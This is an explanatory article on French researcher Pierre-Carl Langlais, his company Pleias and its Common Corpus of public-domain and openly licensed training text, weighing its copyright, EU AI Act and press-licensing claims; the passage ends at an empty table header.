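# Pierre-Carl Langlais in the press on AI trained with open and legal data

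## Who is Pierre-Carl Langlais, and why did reporters call him?

Pierre-Carl Langlais is a French researcher in the digital humanities, which applies computing to literature, history and the press. He co-founded Pleias, a Paris company that trains language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Pleias coordinates Common Corpus, a very large public collection of such text, first released in March 2024. A few months earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had told a committee of the British Parliament that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted material. Journalists wanted to hear from Langlais because Common Corpus seemed to contradict that claim.

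### From newspaper archives to a company

Langlais earned his doctorate in information and communication at the Sorbonne, and the French learned society for that field gave him its best thesis prize in 2016. According to Sorbonne University's profile *LANGLAIS Pierre-Carl*, he then coordinated Numapresse, a project on the history of the French press based on digitised newspapers, and took part in NewsEye, a European project that also used digitised newspapers. This work relies mainly on text mining, which uses software to search, count and classify words in collections too large for anyone to read in full.

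Text mining raises copyright problems because the software needs a copy of whatever it analyses. Langlais wrote about this years before ChatGPT existed. In a 2018 book chapter, he asked whether robots are readers like any others and traced how a copyright exception for text and data mining emerged and became law. A year earlier, he and Joëlle Farchy had written an encyclopaedia entry on Creative Commons, the standard set of licences authors use to let others reuse their work. With Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay, he studied how Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, influenced a dispute over the right to publish photographs of artworks in public places. He is also a Wikipedian. *Common Corpus* (2024), a report by the European think tank Open Future on a talk he gave, describes him as "a passionate advocate for open science", the movement to make research papers and data free to all.

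His slides from July 2023 show him moving towards language models. *Le potentiel de recherche inédit des corpus géants* (Langlais, 2023) was a talk for people who publish scholarly journals, mostly about what researchers can learn by mining large archives. The last part covered the step from large corpora (bodies of text assembled for analysis or training) to large language models, and in its title he called the archives a strategic resource. The old newspapers in which historians had been counting words could also be used to train a model.

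He also worked in business, as head of research at the French firm opsci, according to Mozilla's *Pierre-Carl Langlais*, a short biography by the foundation-backed maker of the Firefox browser. AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025) reports that he founded Pleias in 2024 with Anastasia Stasenko and Ivan Yamshchikov. All three kept ties to universities. Stasenko, the chief executive, lectures in data analysis and digital strategy at Sorbonne-Nouvelle University. Yamshchikov also has a post at the technical university of Würzburg-Schweinfurt in Germany, according to GENCI's *Pleias 1.0* (2025), an account of the project from the French agency for high-performance computing.

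Sources credit different people with coordinating Common Corpus, which the press tends to present as Langlais's project alone. Open Future calls him its coordinator, while the speaker page of State of Open Con, a 2026 conference, says that Stasenko coordinated its creation. Pleias, the company that became known for the collection, now sells synthetic data (training text that a language model has written) and tools for organizing clients' documents. It has also built a small model that identifies safety problems in messages from Paris metro passengers.

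### What it means to train a model on text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that predicts what comes next in a text. Training sets those numbers. First, a tool called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, which then go to the model in long continuous runs. In *Data Commons*, a set of slides on building open models, Langlais and Stasenko describe these runs as forming the "contextual window", the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

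At each position in the sequence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks which token comes next and computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and moves on. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model has learned spelling, grammar, many facts and the habits of the writers it was trained on.

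This is why Langlais talks so much about sources. One heading in the slides with Stasenko is "Corpus is all you need", a play on the title of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Copyright also comes in here because a developer has to copy texts in bulk before a model can learn from them.

A developer can do that without asking each owner if the text is in the public domain or under a permissive licence. Works in the public domain have no copyright protection, usually because the term has run out. In Europe the term lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the work of writers who died in 1953 became free at the start of 2024. Under a permissive licence, the author still holds the copyright but has told everyone in advance that they may reuse the work, sometimes on conditions such as crediting the author. Pleias uses "open data" for both kinds of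 text. Langlais, Stasenko and Arnett (2024) define it as data that are "either non-copyrighted or are published under a permissible license".

### OpenAI's "impossible" and the reply from Paris

OpenAI made its statement in written evidence to a House of Lords committee that was studying language models. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog on 8 January 2024. OpenAI argued that because copyright covers nearly everything people write or make, including blog posts, photographs, scraps of software code and government documents, "it would be impossible to train today's ...". It added that training only on public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might produce "an interesting experiment", but not systems that meet the needs of people today.

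OpenAI claimed that a model trained on old books would not match the leading models or be of much use, not that training one was impossible. Its list of protected material was also too broad in places, since much software has permissive licences and many governments publish documents that anyone can reuse. Langlais said that open administrative data and open scientific publications would bring his collection up to date.

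Pleias published Common Corpus on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The date was 19 March 2024, going by Open Future's *Common Corpus public domain data set released* (2024), a note of 20 March that puts the release on the day before. The announcement, Pleias' *Releasing Common Corpus*, gives the size as 500 billion words, divided as follows:

| Language | Billion words | Share of the total |
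|---|---|---|
| English | 180 | 36% |
| French | 110 | 22% |
| German | 30 | 6% |
| Spanish, Dutch, Italian and all others | about 180 (the remainder) | 36% |

The English part includes 21 million digitised newspapers, by Pleias's count, from the American collection Chronicling America, and large sets of books that the digital historian Sebastian Majstorovic had gathered. Everything in this first release was in the public domain. Pleias said it had collected more, but that the rest was delayed partly because verifying when each copyright had expired was slow. Openly licensed text followed, and in November 2024 the collection grew to about two trillion tokens. The earlier figure of 500 billion counted words, not tokens. By a common rule of thumb for English, four tokens to every three words, that would be roughly 670 billion tokens, and more for languages that tokenizers cut into smaller pieces.

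The French state was involved in building the collection. Pleias thanked Lang:IA, a small public venture supported by the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, which works to make French-language data available for training. *Common Corpus* (2025), the later research paper on the collection, reports that Lang:IA made the cultural heritage part of the corpus possible, and that GENCI and the cloud company Scaleway were among those that helped store and process the data. This made a good story for a reporter in 2024, with a French start-up and a French ministry on one side and the best-known AI company in America on the other.

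However, Pleias had released text in March, not a model. Its announcement was fairly careful, saying that the release "aims to show" that training without copyrighted content is possible. The Euronews article was less careful. It recalled OpenAI's claim that this was "impossible" and told readers that one French start-up "has proved you can". Those are the reporter's words, not Langlais's, and text alone cannot prove them. The release usefully showed that the raw material exists in quantity, but left open how good a model it would make. Open Future had written in its note of 20 March that it "remains to be seen" whether public domain collections can compete with newer, protected writing.

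On 5 December 2024 Pleias released Pleias 1.0, a family of three small base models with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, and two versions specialised in answering questions from documents. Langlais signed the announcement with Stasenko and Catherine Arnett. Its title, *They Said It Couldn’t Be Done*, was plainly aimed at OpenAI.

### The press record

The American technology magazine Wired ran an article in March 2024. Scire (2024), in *Here's proof you can train an AI model without copyrighted content*, pointed to it on 21 March on Nieman Lab, Harvard's site about the future of journalism. Euronews Next, the technology section of the European broadcaster, interviewed Langlais that spring. Later articles covered the company's products. Willison (2024), in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*, wrote about the December models on the day they came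 out. He noted that Pleias had run its own benchmark and said he looked forward to results from other people. Franzen (2025), in *Ethically trained AI startup Pleias releases new small reasoning models*, reported for the technology news site VentureBeat on two more models, which give citations with their answers.

| Date | Outlet | Kind of piece | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Wired | Article | English |
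| Spring 2024 | Euronews Next | News article built on an interview | English |
| 2 May 2024 | Open Future | Think tank's report of a talk he gave in April | English |
| 5 December 2024 | Simon Willison's blog | Short post on the Pleias 1.0 models | English |
| Spring 2025 | VentureBeat, by Franzen | News report on two new models | English |
| 19 December 2025 | AI World | One-minute company profile, without quotations | English |

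The Euronews interview is the main source on this short list for what Langlais told a reporter in his own words. In it, he spoke about competition with OpenAI, newspapers' contracts with AI companies and the limits of old text. Open Future's report mostly paraphrases him, and its writers say they agree with him. The post on the Pleias 1.0 models quotes the company's announcement, including its claim that these are the first models trained exclusively on open data. Franzen more cautiously called them "among the first and only to date".

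Langlais appears surprisingly little in the French press, given that he is French and a ministry backs his project. Le Monde published an article on 19 April 2026 about where AI companies get their large amounts of training text, which the news aggregator PulseAugur lists under *AI firms source vast text datasets for LLM training, raising copyright concerns*. No quotation from Langlais has been found in Le Monde, RFI's reporting on European AI, other French outlets or French radio.

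Langlais also does not discuss catastrophic AI risk, the danger that AI systems might cause mass deaths or slip out of human control, in the Euronews interview or in the talk that Open Future reported. His worries in both are economic and cultural. He told the Open Future audience that developers treat whatever is online as free, that archives built to preserve the web now supply commercial training data, and that some of the text behind GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was probably pirated. He also suspected that models pick up the conversational style of the low-paid workers abroad who label and correct their answers. He opened the talk by saying that AI is not an autonomous form of intelligence, which in context was a point about data rather than a dismissal of the larger fears. A model's abilities come from its corpus, he said, so whoever chooses the corpus decides "what ideology and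 culture we are going to reproduce".

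## What did he say makes training data legal, and does the claim hold?

Langlais argues that developers can avoid copyright disputes by choosing the right texts at the start. When Pleias announced the first release in March 2024, it wrote that Common Corpus shows it is possible to train open models "on sources without copyright concerns". After the collection had passed two trillion tokens, Stasenko and Langlais wrote in *Announcing Common Corpus* that "open" data must be available to anyone and entirely under permissive licences. They added that their public domain books came without the "legal or ethical challenges other developers face".

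All of this is company writing, some of it under Langlais's name, and other outlets mostly repeated it. Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* said developers could train on such material "without any problems". Mozilla went further on its page about the project, writing that the data raised no concerns under copyright or the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The claim is strong for the old books but weaker for much of the other data.

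### Three ways for a text to qualify

Common Corpus includes works that are out of copyright or under a permissive licence, as well as texts that public bodies have issued on free terms. American federal documents have no copyright, while many other governments keep the copyright and release their documents under an open licence.

Official archives also hold texts that officials did not write. Common Corpus has nearly 10 billion tokens of annual reports that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. These reports make up only about half a percent of the corpus. Pleias counts them as public domain, but the companies wrote them, and filing a text with a federal agency does not make it a federal work.

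The *Common Corpus* paper gives token counts for the ten most common licences. Grouped by what they ask of a user, they look like this:

| Terms | Billion tokens | Share | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 1,139 | 57% | Nothing |
| Creative Commons BY | 290 | 15% | Credit the author |
| MIT, Apache and BSD software licences | 235 | 12% | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
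| Creative Commons BY-SA | 75 | 4% | Credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms |
| Everything else | 260 | 13% | Varies |

So about 30% of the corpus, or 600 billion tokens, has an owner who gave permission on a condition.

### When does a copyright run out?

Copyright in Europe usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, running to the end of the calendar year. The books of an author who died in 1955 therefore entered the public domain on 1 January 2026.

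For older publications, American copyright instead lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so a New York newspaper from 1930 was also in the public domain by 1 January 2026. It may have entered the public domain decades earlier, because owners in that period had to renew their copyrights and many never did.

Because one rule counts from a death and the other from a publication, the same book can be free on one side of the Atlantic only:

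| Text | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Novel of 1950 by a Dutch author who died in 1955 | Free since 1 January 2026 | In copyright until the end of 2045 |
| Novel of 1930 by a Dutch author who died in 1970 | In copyright until the end of 2040 | Free since 1 January 2026 |

This is awkward for a collection that people download everywhere. Langlais contributed to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), which warns that a work published in several countries can take many lawyers to clear. The paper also cites a New York Public Library estimate that some 480,000 American books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyrights, but nobody has yet worked out which books these are.

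Pleias handled this cautiously. For authors from outside the United States, it used a copyright term of life plus 70 years, looking up dates of death in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. For American authors, it used publication plus 95 years. For collective works such as newspapers, and works whose author it could not identify, it mostly kept only those published before 1884. That year comes from subtracting 70 twice from 2024. An author who published in 1883 would have had to live until 1954 for the work to be in copyright in 2024, which is possible but rare.

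The company's own list of sources does not fit these rules well. One set of American newspapers runs to 1963, a German set to 1957 and a European set to 1990. Together the three hold about 239 billion tokens, or 12% of the corpus, though most of that text is probably much older than those end dates. An American paper from 1963 is free of copyright only if its owner failed to maintain the copyright, and Pleias says it did not try to include unrenewed works. The copyright on a news article written in Europe in 1990 cannot have expired yet.

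Pleias ran its own checks only where it could not rely on the guarantee of an established library or museum, so the claim "without copyright concerns" sometimes depends on a librarian's judgement. The American newspapers, for example, come from the Library of Congress, which is a reasonable authority to trust.

### What do other developers rely on?

Most large developers use copyrighted text and argue that the law lets them. In the United States they rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the harm to the owner's market, so a developer finds out for certain whether its copying was legal only after someone sues.

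Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November that American courts had not settled the matter. The first appeal ruling, on 29 September, went against the developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the court held that Ross had infringed copyright when it built a legal search tool with material derived from a competitor's case summaries. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, the kind that writes text.

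Europe instead has a specific exception, set out in a 2019 directive, that lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. A publisher can opt out with a machine-readable notice on its website. Developers say training is a form of mining.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice on this in November, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he analysed them anyway. He concluded that training involves copying, but he saw no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable harm to their owners, which favours the developers. The opinion does not bind the court, which had yet to rule, according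 to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

The paper Langlais worked on with Baack and colleagues states that the EU and Japan allow training without permission under certain restrictions, and calls the American position more ambiguous. Langlais therefore cannot claim that everyone else is breaking the law, and the paper does not claim this.

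His best legal argument is that the European exception lets a developer copy a novel to analyse it, but not post it online for other developers. Pleias wanted to publish all its training data, so it needed texts that anyone may redistribute. The *Common Corpus* paper gives examples of projects that lacked such rights. Books3, a widely used collection of books, disappeared after a takedown demand, and the maker of a Dutch model called GEITje withdrew it after complaints about its training data. Researchers who had built on such work could no longer reproduce their results. For people doing open research, that loss matters more than whether a court would eventually have ruled the training legal.

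### A source and a licence for each document

Pleias backs up the claim by recording where its data comes from. Documents in Common Corpus come labelled with a licence, a language, a collection name and, usually, the web address of the source. A developer who distrusts one licence can filter out everything under it and train on the rest.

The company mostly took these labels from existing catalogues. For scientific papers it used OpenAlex, a free index of research that lists a licence for each paper, and kept only those marked as public domain, Creative Commons BY or BY-SA. Each piece of code has a link to its original page on GitHub, the site where programmers share software.

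GENCI says that every document has metadata on its conditions of reuse, and that this guarantees "unprecedented legal security". In one place, the research paper has a slightly weaker claim, that the source address and licence are available for "the vast majority of the corpus".

Some enthusiasts also overstated what provenance shows. Common Corpus lets an outsider check what went into a model's training, which is far more than most developers allow, but it cannot trace each sentence the model writes back to the texts behind it. Techdirt wrote that open data leads to "auditable models", and one of its readers objected that a real audit would require that kind of tracing.

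### Were the models "fully EU AI Act compliant"?

In December 2024 Pleias announced that its new models were "the first fully EU AI Act compliant models", referring to the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. LaLIST (2024), a French listing of research news, repeated the sentence word for word four days later.

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. They must also provide technical documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. Open-source developers are mostly exempt from the documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*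 explains the duties, the exemptions and the official template for the summary.

Pleias was in a good position on substance. A summary can describe training data in broad terms, and Pleias had gone further by publishing most of its data. Opt-outs matter little to a developer that does not use the text and data mining exception.

But the claim of being "fully" compliant was premature. The duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2024, the official template did not exist, and the code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties, was a first draft, as the company noted in its announcement. Nobody could have confirmed then that a model complied or that it was the first to do so.

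The smaller models may not even fall under these rules. In July 2025 the European Commission advised that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats. The 1.2-billion-parameter model went through the whole corpus once and a filtered half of it three times, about 5 trillion tokens in all. That gives 6 × 1.2 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹², or about 3.6 × 10²², roughly a third of the threshold. The 350-million-parameter model is far below it. By this measure, both may comply simply because the duties do not apply to them.

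Later wording was more careful and much easier to defend. In October 2025, GENCI called the project "compatible with EU AI Act requirements for transparency, documentation, and governance".

Mozilla's claim about the GDPR is harder to defend. Pleias used software to find personal details and replace them with invented ones. With its standard settings, the software caught phone numbers in only 55% to 60% of the texts that contained them. Pleias raised this to 85% by adding its own search patterns, but the software still missed phone numbers in about one in seven of these texts.

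### Credit, wrong labels and machine-written text

Willison, who was friendly to the project, listed the main objections in his post on the models. He expected people to find licensing problems, and had already seen questions about the GitHub code and Wikipedia articles, both of which require credit.

The collection can meet that duty fairly well, since each text can be traced to a source and a licence, but a trained model can't, because its parameters come with no list of authors. If the model writes a few lines of code that closely follow someone's program, the copyright notice will usually be missing. Wikipedia's licence also requires people who adapt an article to share the result on the same terms, and it is unsettled whether a model is an adaptation of the articles it was trained on.

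If fair use or the mining exception makes permission unnecessary, the licence conditions hardly matter for training, but developers also have less need of open data. Open data is valuable if training does need permission, but then the conditions on those 600 billion tokens apply in full. Pleias would like the licences to count as permission without having to worry much about their terms.

The developers of KL3M, a smaller collection of mostly American legal and administrative text, were stricter and left Wikipedia out. According to Baack and colleagues' entry on KL3M, they did so because any individual Wikipedia contributor could still sue over the licence terms. The closest Pleias comes to a reply is its metadata, which a cautious developer can use to drop everything that requires credit and still have more than 1.1 trillion public domain tokens.

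Licence labels can also be wrong. Baack and colleagues give the example of a fully protected web article that includes one photograph under a Creative Commons licence. Software detects the licence and wrongly applies it to the whole article. Pleias avoided most of these errors by using a few known sites instead of general web pages.

One of those sites is YouTube, from which it took transcripts of about two million videos marked Creative Commons BY. The uploader chooses that label, and people upload things they do not own. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group building a similar set of transcripts, admitted in the same paper that it had not yet checked whether the labels were correct. The paper also proposes a "safe harbor", a legal rule that would give organizations time to correct licensing mistakes before anyone could punish them, which is sensible but would be unnecessary for people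 who had no copyright concerns.

Willison's last objection was about synthetic data. Pleias had added more than 30 billion words written by other models, which it described only as "models allowing for outputs reuse". That phrase means the models' makers let people reuse the outputs, but it doesn't cover what the models were trained on. If their training data included unlicensed text, Willison wrote, the practice "could be seen as a form of copyright laundering".

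Models of this kind also helped to prepare Common Corpus. Pleias repaired bad scans with OCRonos, a tool the research paper describes as built on Meta's Llama 3. The tool usually corrects spelling and spacing, but on badly damaged pages it can rewrite the text. Some passages attributed to eighteenth- or nineteenth-century sources may therefore have been partly written by a model whose training data Meta has not published.

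The laundering charge is probably weaker in law than it sounds. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so a synthetic paragraph that copies nobody's wording is unlikely to infringe. GENCI calls the synthetic data "fully compliant with European copyright law", which may well be right. The charge is a stronger objection to the company's claim that it trained "exclusively on open data", because some of its training data was generated by other models that may have been trained on text that wasn't open. In January 2025, Baack and colleagues, including Langlais, advised developers to publish the prompts, the source texts and the names of the models behind any synthetic data. Pleias had not named the models in its announcement a month earlier.

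## Why did he object to newspapers selling their texts to AI companies?

On 13 March 2024, about a week before Pleias released Common Corpus, Le Monde announced that it had licensed its articles to OpenAI. That spring, Langlais told Euronews that the deal was "a really big concern" because "they may have to obey US companies", apparently meaning Le Monde and other European publishers that signed similar deals. He found it especially worrying because Le Monde is one of France's most important media outlets, and said such deals were creating "this kind of command system".

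### What Le Monde sold

Le Monde said in a statement that its contract with OpenAI would last several years. OpenAI may use the newspaper's articles to train its models and to answer questions in ChatGPT. Answers that use the articles must show Le Monde's logo, the articles' titles and a link. The contract excludes photographs and news agency copy. Le Monde gets money and can build its own tools with OpenAI's technology.

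OpenAI announced its deal with Le Monde alongside a similar one with Prisa Media, the Spanish owner of El País. Neither Le Monde nor OpenAI gave a price. *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the newspaper shares 25% of its revenue from AI deals with its staff journalists.

Le Monde promised that the contract would not limit its journalists' freedom to investigate OpenAI, and it has since published an article on where AI companies get their training text. But a newspaper that did let such a contract limit its reporting would be unlikely to say so, so the promise and the article are only weak evidence that Le Monde's reporting is unaffected.

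Commercial dependence is easier to document. *De l'internet à l'IA, bis repetita entre médias et géants du numérique?* (Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios, 2024) traces it back to 2002, when Google launched its news service without asking publishers. By the end of that decade, Google and Facebook supplied almost half the traffic to French and American news sites. The platforms later paid some publishers, but very unequally. Google agreed to pay the Le Monde group €1.5 million a year for reusing its articles, and a local paper, La Voix de la Haute-Marne, €12,500. OpenAI was selective too. French publishers' associations asked it for deals, but six months after the Le Monde deal was announced, no other French title had one. "Obey" is a strong word, but the paper also describes rich buyers that choose their partners and can impose terms.

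Refusing to sign would not have made a newspaper independent either. As Papaevangelou and colleagues recount, Google admitted to the French competition authority that it had trained a model partly on press articles without telling the publishers. It later let them opt out but said it could not remove their articles from models it had already trained. Le Monde had opted out of AI training in 2023 and presented the OpenAI contract as a further step in protecting its work. For such a publisher, the realistic alternative to a licence may have been having its articles used without payment.

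### Free text as a rival to paid text

Langlais also had an economic argument. Euronews reported that he thought Common Corpus could level the playing field "by lowering the value of copyrighted data", in the journalist's words.

The reasoning starts from what a developer gains by paying. If free text alone can produce a good model, a licence is worth only the improvement that the licensed text adds. In symbols, which are not his, the most a developer should pay is

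*p* = *V*(*F* + *L*) − *V*(*F*),

where *V* is what the model can earn, *F* the free text and *L* the licensed text. Suppose a model trained on both would earn €10 million and one trained on free text €4 million. The licence is then worth up to €6 million. If a better free corpus raises the second figure to €8 million and leaves the first alone, the licence is worth only €2 million. A start-up that cannot afford it gives up much less and has a better chance of competing. Langlais told Euronews that the corpus could "create an incentive for competition" with companies like OpenAI.

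He also expected companies to cooperate once a corpus was public, because they would have a "shared interest to make it better and avoid duplication". Otherwise, ten developers who wanted clean text from the same scanned newspapers would each have to make the same repairs. His co-founder Stasenko made a related argument at a meeting in Quebec in November 2024. Casemajor (2025), in *Synthèse de la journée d’étude Communs du numérique et IA*, reports that she wanted to supply suitable data to mid-sized companies outside the large groups.

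Langlais explained his objection more fully in an April 2024 talk, which Open Future reported in *Common Corpus*. The talk was about AI as a commons, a resource that a community produces, shares and governs together, like Wikipedia. He expected the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft to push AI companies into licensing deals. Le Monde's contract and a deal between Reddit and Google were early examples. He argued that only the largest companies could afford such deals, so licensing would keep everyone else out. In their slides, he and Stasenko add that a media company or platform might sell texts whose authors never agreed to the sale.

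In the slides, Langlais and Stasenko went further and wrote that "only OpenAI and Google could afford costly deals". That was too pessimistic. Perplexity, a much smaller American AI search company, has since signed with both Le Monde and Le Figaro, and the French developer Mistral has a contract with the news agency AFP. But both companies are well funded for start-ups, so their deals are weak evidence of what a company like Pleias could afford.

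A bigger weakness is that OpenAI can also use Common Corpus for free. The corpus makes entering the market cheaper, but the leading companies can combine it with licensed text and whatever they have collected from the web. How much that advantage matters depends on how good a model trained only on free text can be.

Large companies may also take far more from a commons than they contribute. At the Quebec meeting, Liam Wyatt of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, said that small donations no longer easily covered the cost of serving these companies. The foundation therefore sells them high-volume access, while the text stays free.

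### Does a free corpus make news cheaper?

Free text lowers the price of protected text only where AI companies can use it instead. If the two serve different purposes, a larger free corpus may make protected text more valuable, because it can help produce a better model, which can do more with a supply of news.

Common Corpus contains no current journalism. Papaevangelou and colleagues give the examples of someone asking a chatbot what is happening in Gaza now and which events since the creation of Israel led to it. Answering the first question requires today's news and answering the second requires a newspaper's archives, so a newspaper from 1910 helps with neither. A chatbot can also look up articles when someone asks a question, which requires continuing access to a newspaper that a training corpus cannot provide.

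Most of the later French deals are for this kind of access. Brooker describes Le Monde's contracts with Perplexity and Meta. Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026) covers the deal signed by the media division of the luxury group LVMH, which owns Les Echos and Le Parisien. OpenAI announced its deal with Le Figaro two days later.

| Date | Publisher and AI company | Training | Use in answers |
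|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Le Monde and OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with links |
| May 2025 | Le Monde and Perplexity | No | Yes |
| December 2025 | Le Monde and Meta | Not mentioned | Yes, in real time, with links |
| 16 November 2026 | LVMH's media and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Summaries and excerpts, with links |
| 18 November 2026 | Le Figaro and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Summaries and excerpts from current and archive articles, with links |

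Langlais could find the third column somewhat encouraging, since only the oldest contract clearly pays for training. But this may also be because AI companies believe that fair use or the EU's mining exception already lets them train on news, or because they copied what they wanted years ago. The prices are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether training text has become cheaper.

Demand for current news has not collapsed. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told Brooker that the deals bring in a "significant amount of new revenue". He said people who read its stories on ChatGPT become paying subscribers 20 times more often than those who read them on Facebook. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reported in June that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Future (2026), a publisher of specialist titles, announced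 on 3 December that it had renewed its contract with OpenAI.

Other publishers want to bargain together, which might reduce the imbalance Langlais complained about. According to Puremédias' *L'AFP, Radio France, le New York Times rejoignent une coalition de médias* (2026), about forty media organizations joined an international coalition in October to seek fair payment from AI companies.

### Other ways of paying authors

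In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, AFP reported. The settlement covers roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so this is not a market price for training text. The remaining claim was that Anthropic had downloaded and kept pirated copies. The case supports Langlais and Stasenko's statement in their slides that the largest models were trained on pirated content, at least for one company. It also fits Langlais's argument about competition, since Anthropic could afford a settlement that would have bankrupted a small developer.

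Mistral proposed something quite different in March 2026. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, suggested a levy of 1.0% to 1.5% of revenue on companies that sell AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The money would go to a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector, and companies that paid would be protected from lawsuits for training on material accessible on the web. Publishers could still sign their own deals. AFP noted that Mensch had an interest in the proposal. A month earlier, the French news site Mediapart had accused Mistral of training on works including *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respects opt-outs, but that popular works are copied online so often that they are hard to exclude completely.

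A levy would address Langlais's objection about cost better than private contracts do. At 1.5% of revenue, a company with €1 million in revenue would pay €15,000 and one with €1 billion would pay €15 million, so the fee would not shut out small developers. But it would hurt Pleias, because any competitor could pay for the legal safety that Pleias gets by choosing its texts carefully. If the levy applied to every seller, Pleias would also be paying for texts it had never used.

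Many authors want both consent and payment. In April 2026 the French authors' society Scam circulated *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), an appeal on behalf of writers, journalists, press publishers and others. The signatories complain that AI companies use their work without permission or payment, and that nobody can prove it while the training data stays secret. They supported a bill by the senator Laure Darcos under which a developer would have to show that it had not used a work if there were serious signs that it had.

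The French Senate had passed the bill unanimously. Mistral and the digital industry association Afnum were still fighting it in November, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Mensch still preferred a levy, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an automated news summary. The National Assembly then ran out of time to debate the bill on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

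Pleias would have little to fear from such a law because it can show people most of what it trained on. But its approach gives authors only part of what they want, because a developer that uses no protected text respects their refusal but owes them no payment. If Langlais's plan worked perfectly, authors would earn nothing from training. Glyn Moody argued in Techdirt that publishers would be wise to fund Common Corpus because it avoids copyright disputes. But publishers seem to have little reason to pay for something that Langlais hoped would make their archives less valuable.

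### The Open Source Initiative's opposite worry

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, feared that Common Corpus might help large rights holders if everyone accepted public domain text as the only proper basis for open AI. Its 2024 post, *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI*, still calls the collection "a useful achievement" that lets researchers work with less risk of a lawsuit.

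Large technology companies have gathered data for decades and, unlike small competitors and academics, can pay for licences or fight in court. According to the post, if open projects also limit themselves to public domain text, their datasets will never match the size of private ones, and the dominant companies will be even safer. The post also raises the question of who really benefits from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose makers owned or licensed their data or took it from the public domain.

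In the post, the author also worried that legislators might see projects like this as part of a consensus that creators need protection from AI, and pass stricter copyright laws. Such laws rarely get weaker, and the author expected large corporations to gain more from them than small creators would. The author preferred a proposal by Open Future and Creative Commons for a shared collection of books for AI training.

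Langlais may never have directly answered the complaint about size, though Pleias partly addressed it by adding openly licensed text after the first release. Common Corpus, at two trillion tokens, was still much smaller than the training data of Meta's Llama 3, which Langlais and Stasenko's slides put at more than 15 trillion, over seven times as many.

Langlais and the Open Source Initiative are closer on policy than the post suggests. Both think licensing deals favour the richest companies. Langlais has written sympathetically about open licences for years and is hardly a defender of stricter copyright. The organization that hosted his talk also helped write the proposal the post recommends.

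The French bill gives some idea of whether the fear was justified. Senators voted for stronger protection, as the post predicted legislators might. But in its appeal, Scam neither argues that developers could manage with open data nor mentions Common Corpus.

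## Can models trained only on open data be good enough?

Langlais told Euronews in spring 2024 that relying on text old enough to be free to use brings "a range of issues about having the language be up to date". He added that "ethical issues may be different". Both problems arise because a model picks up the vocabulary and attitudes of the writers it learns from. In a newspaper from 1910, "wireless" refers to radio, and insulting descriptions of colonised peoples are an ordinary part of news reports.

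He suggested three remedies. Administrative documents, which European governments publish in large amounts, would add current laws, institutions and vocabulary. Open scientific papers would add recent knowledge and examples of careful argument. Synthetic data could help with the rest, because a model that already writes modern prose can turn an old or dry document into questions, explanations and conversations in today's language. Euronews cited a 2022 MIT finding about videos in support of synthetic data, but this is weak evidence about text.

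### What the larger corpus added

The collection that Pleias released in November 2024 had large amounts of both administrative and scientific text. Willison (2024), in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*, listed the token counts of its five parts:

| Part of Common Corpus | Billion tokens | Share |
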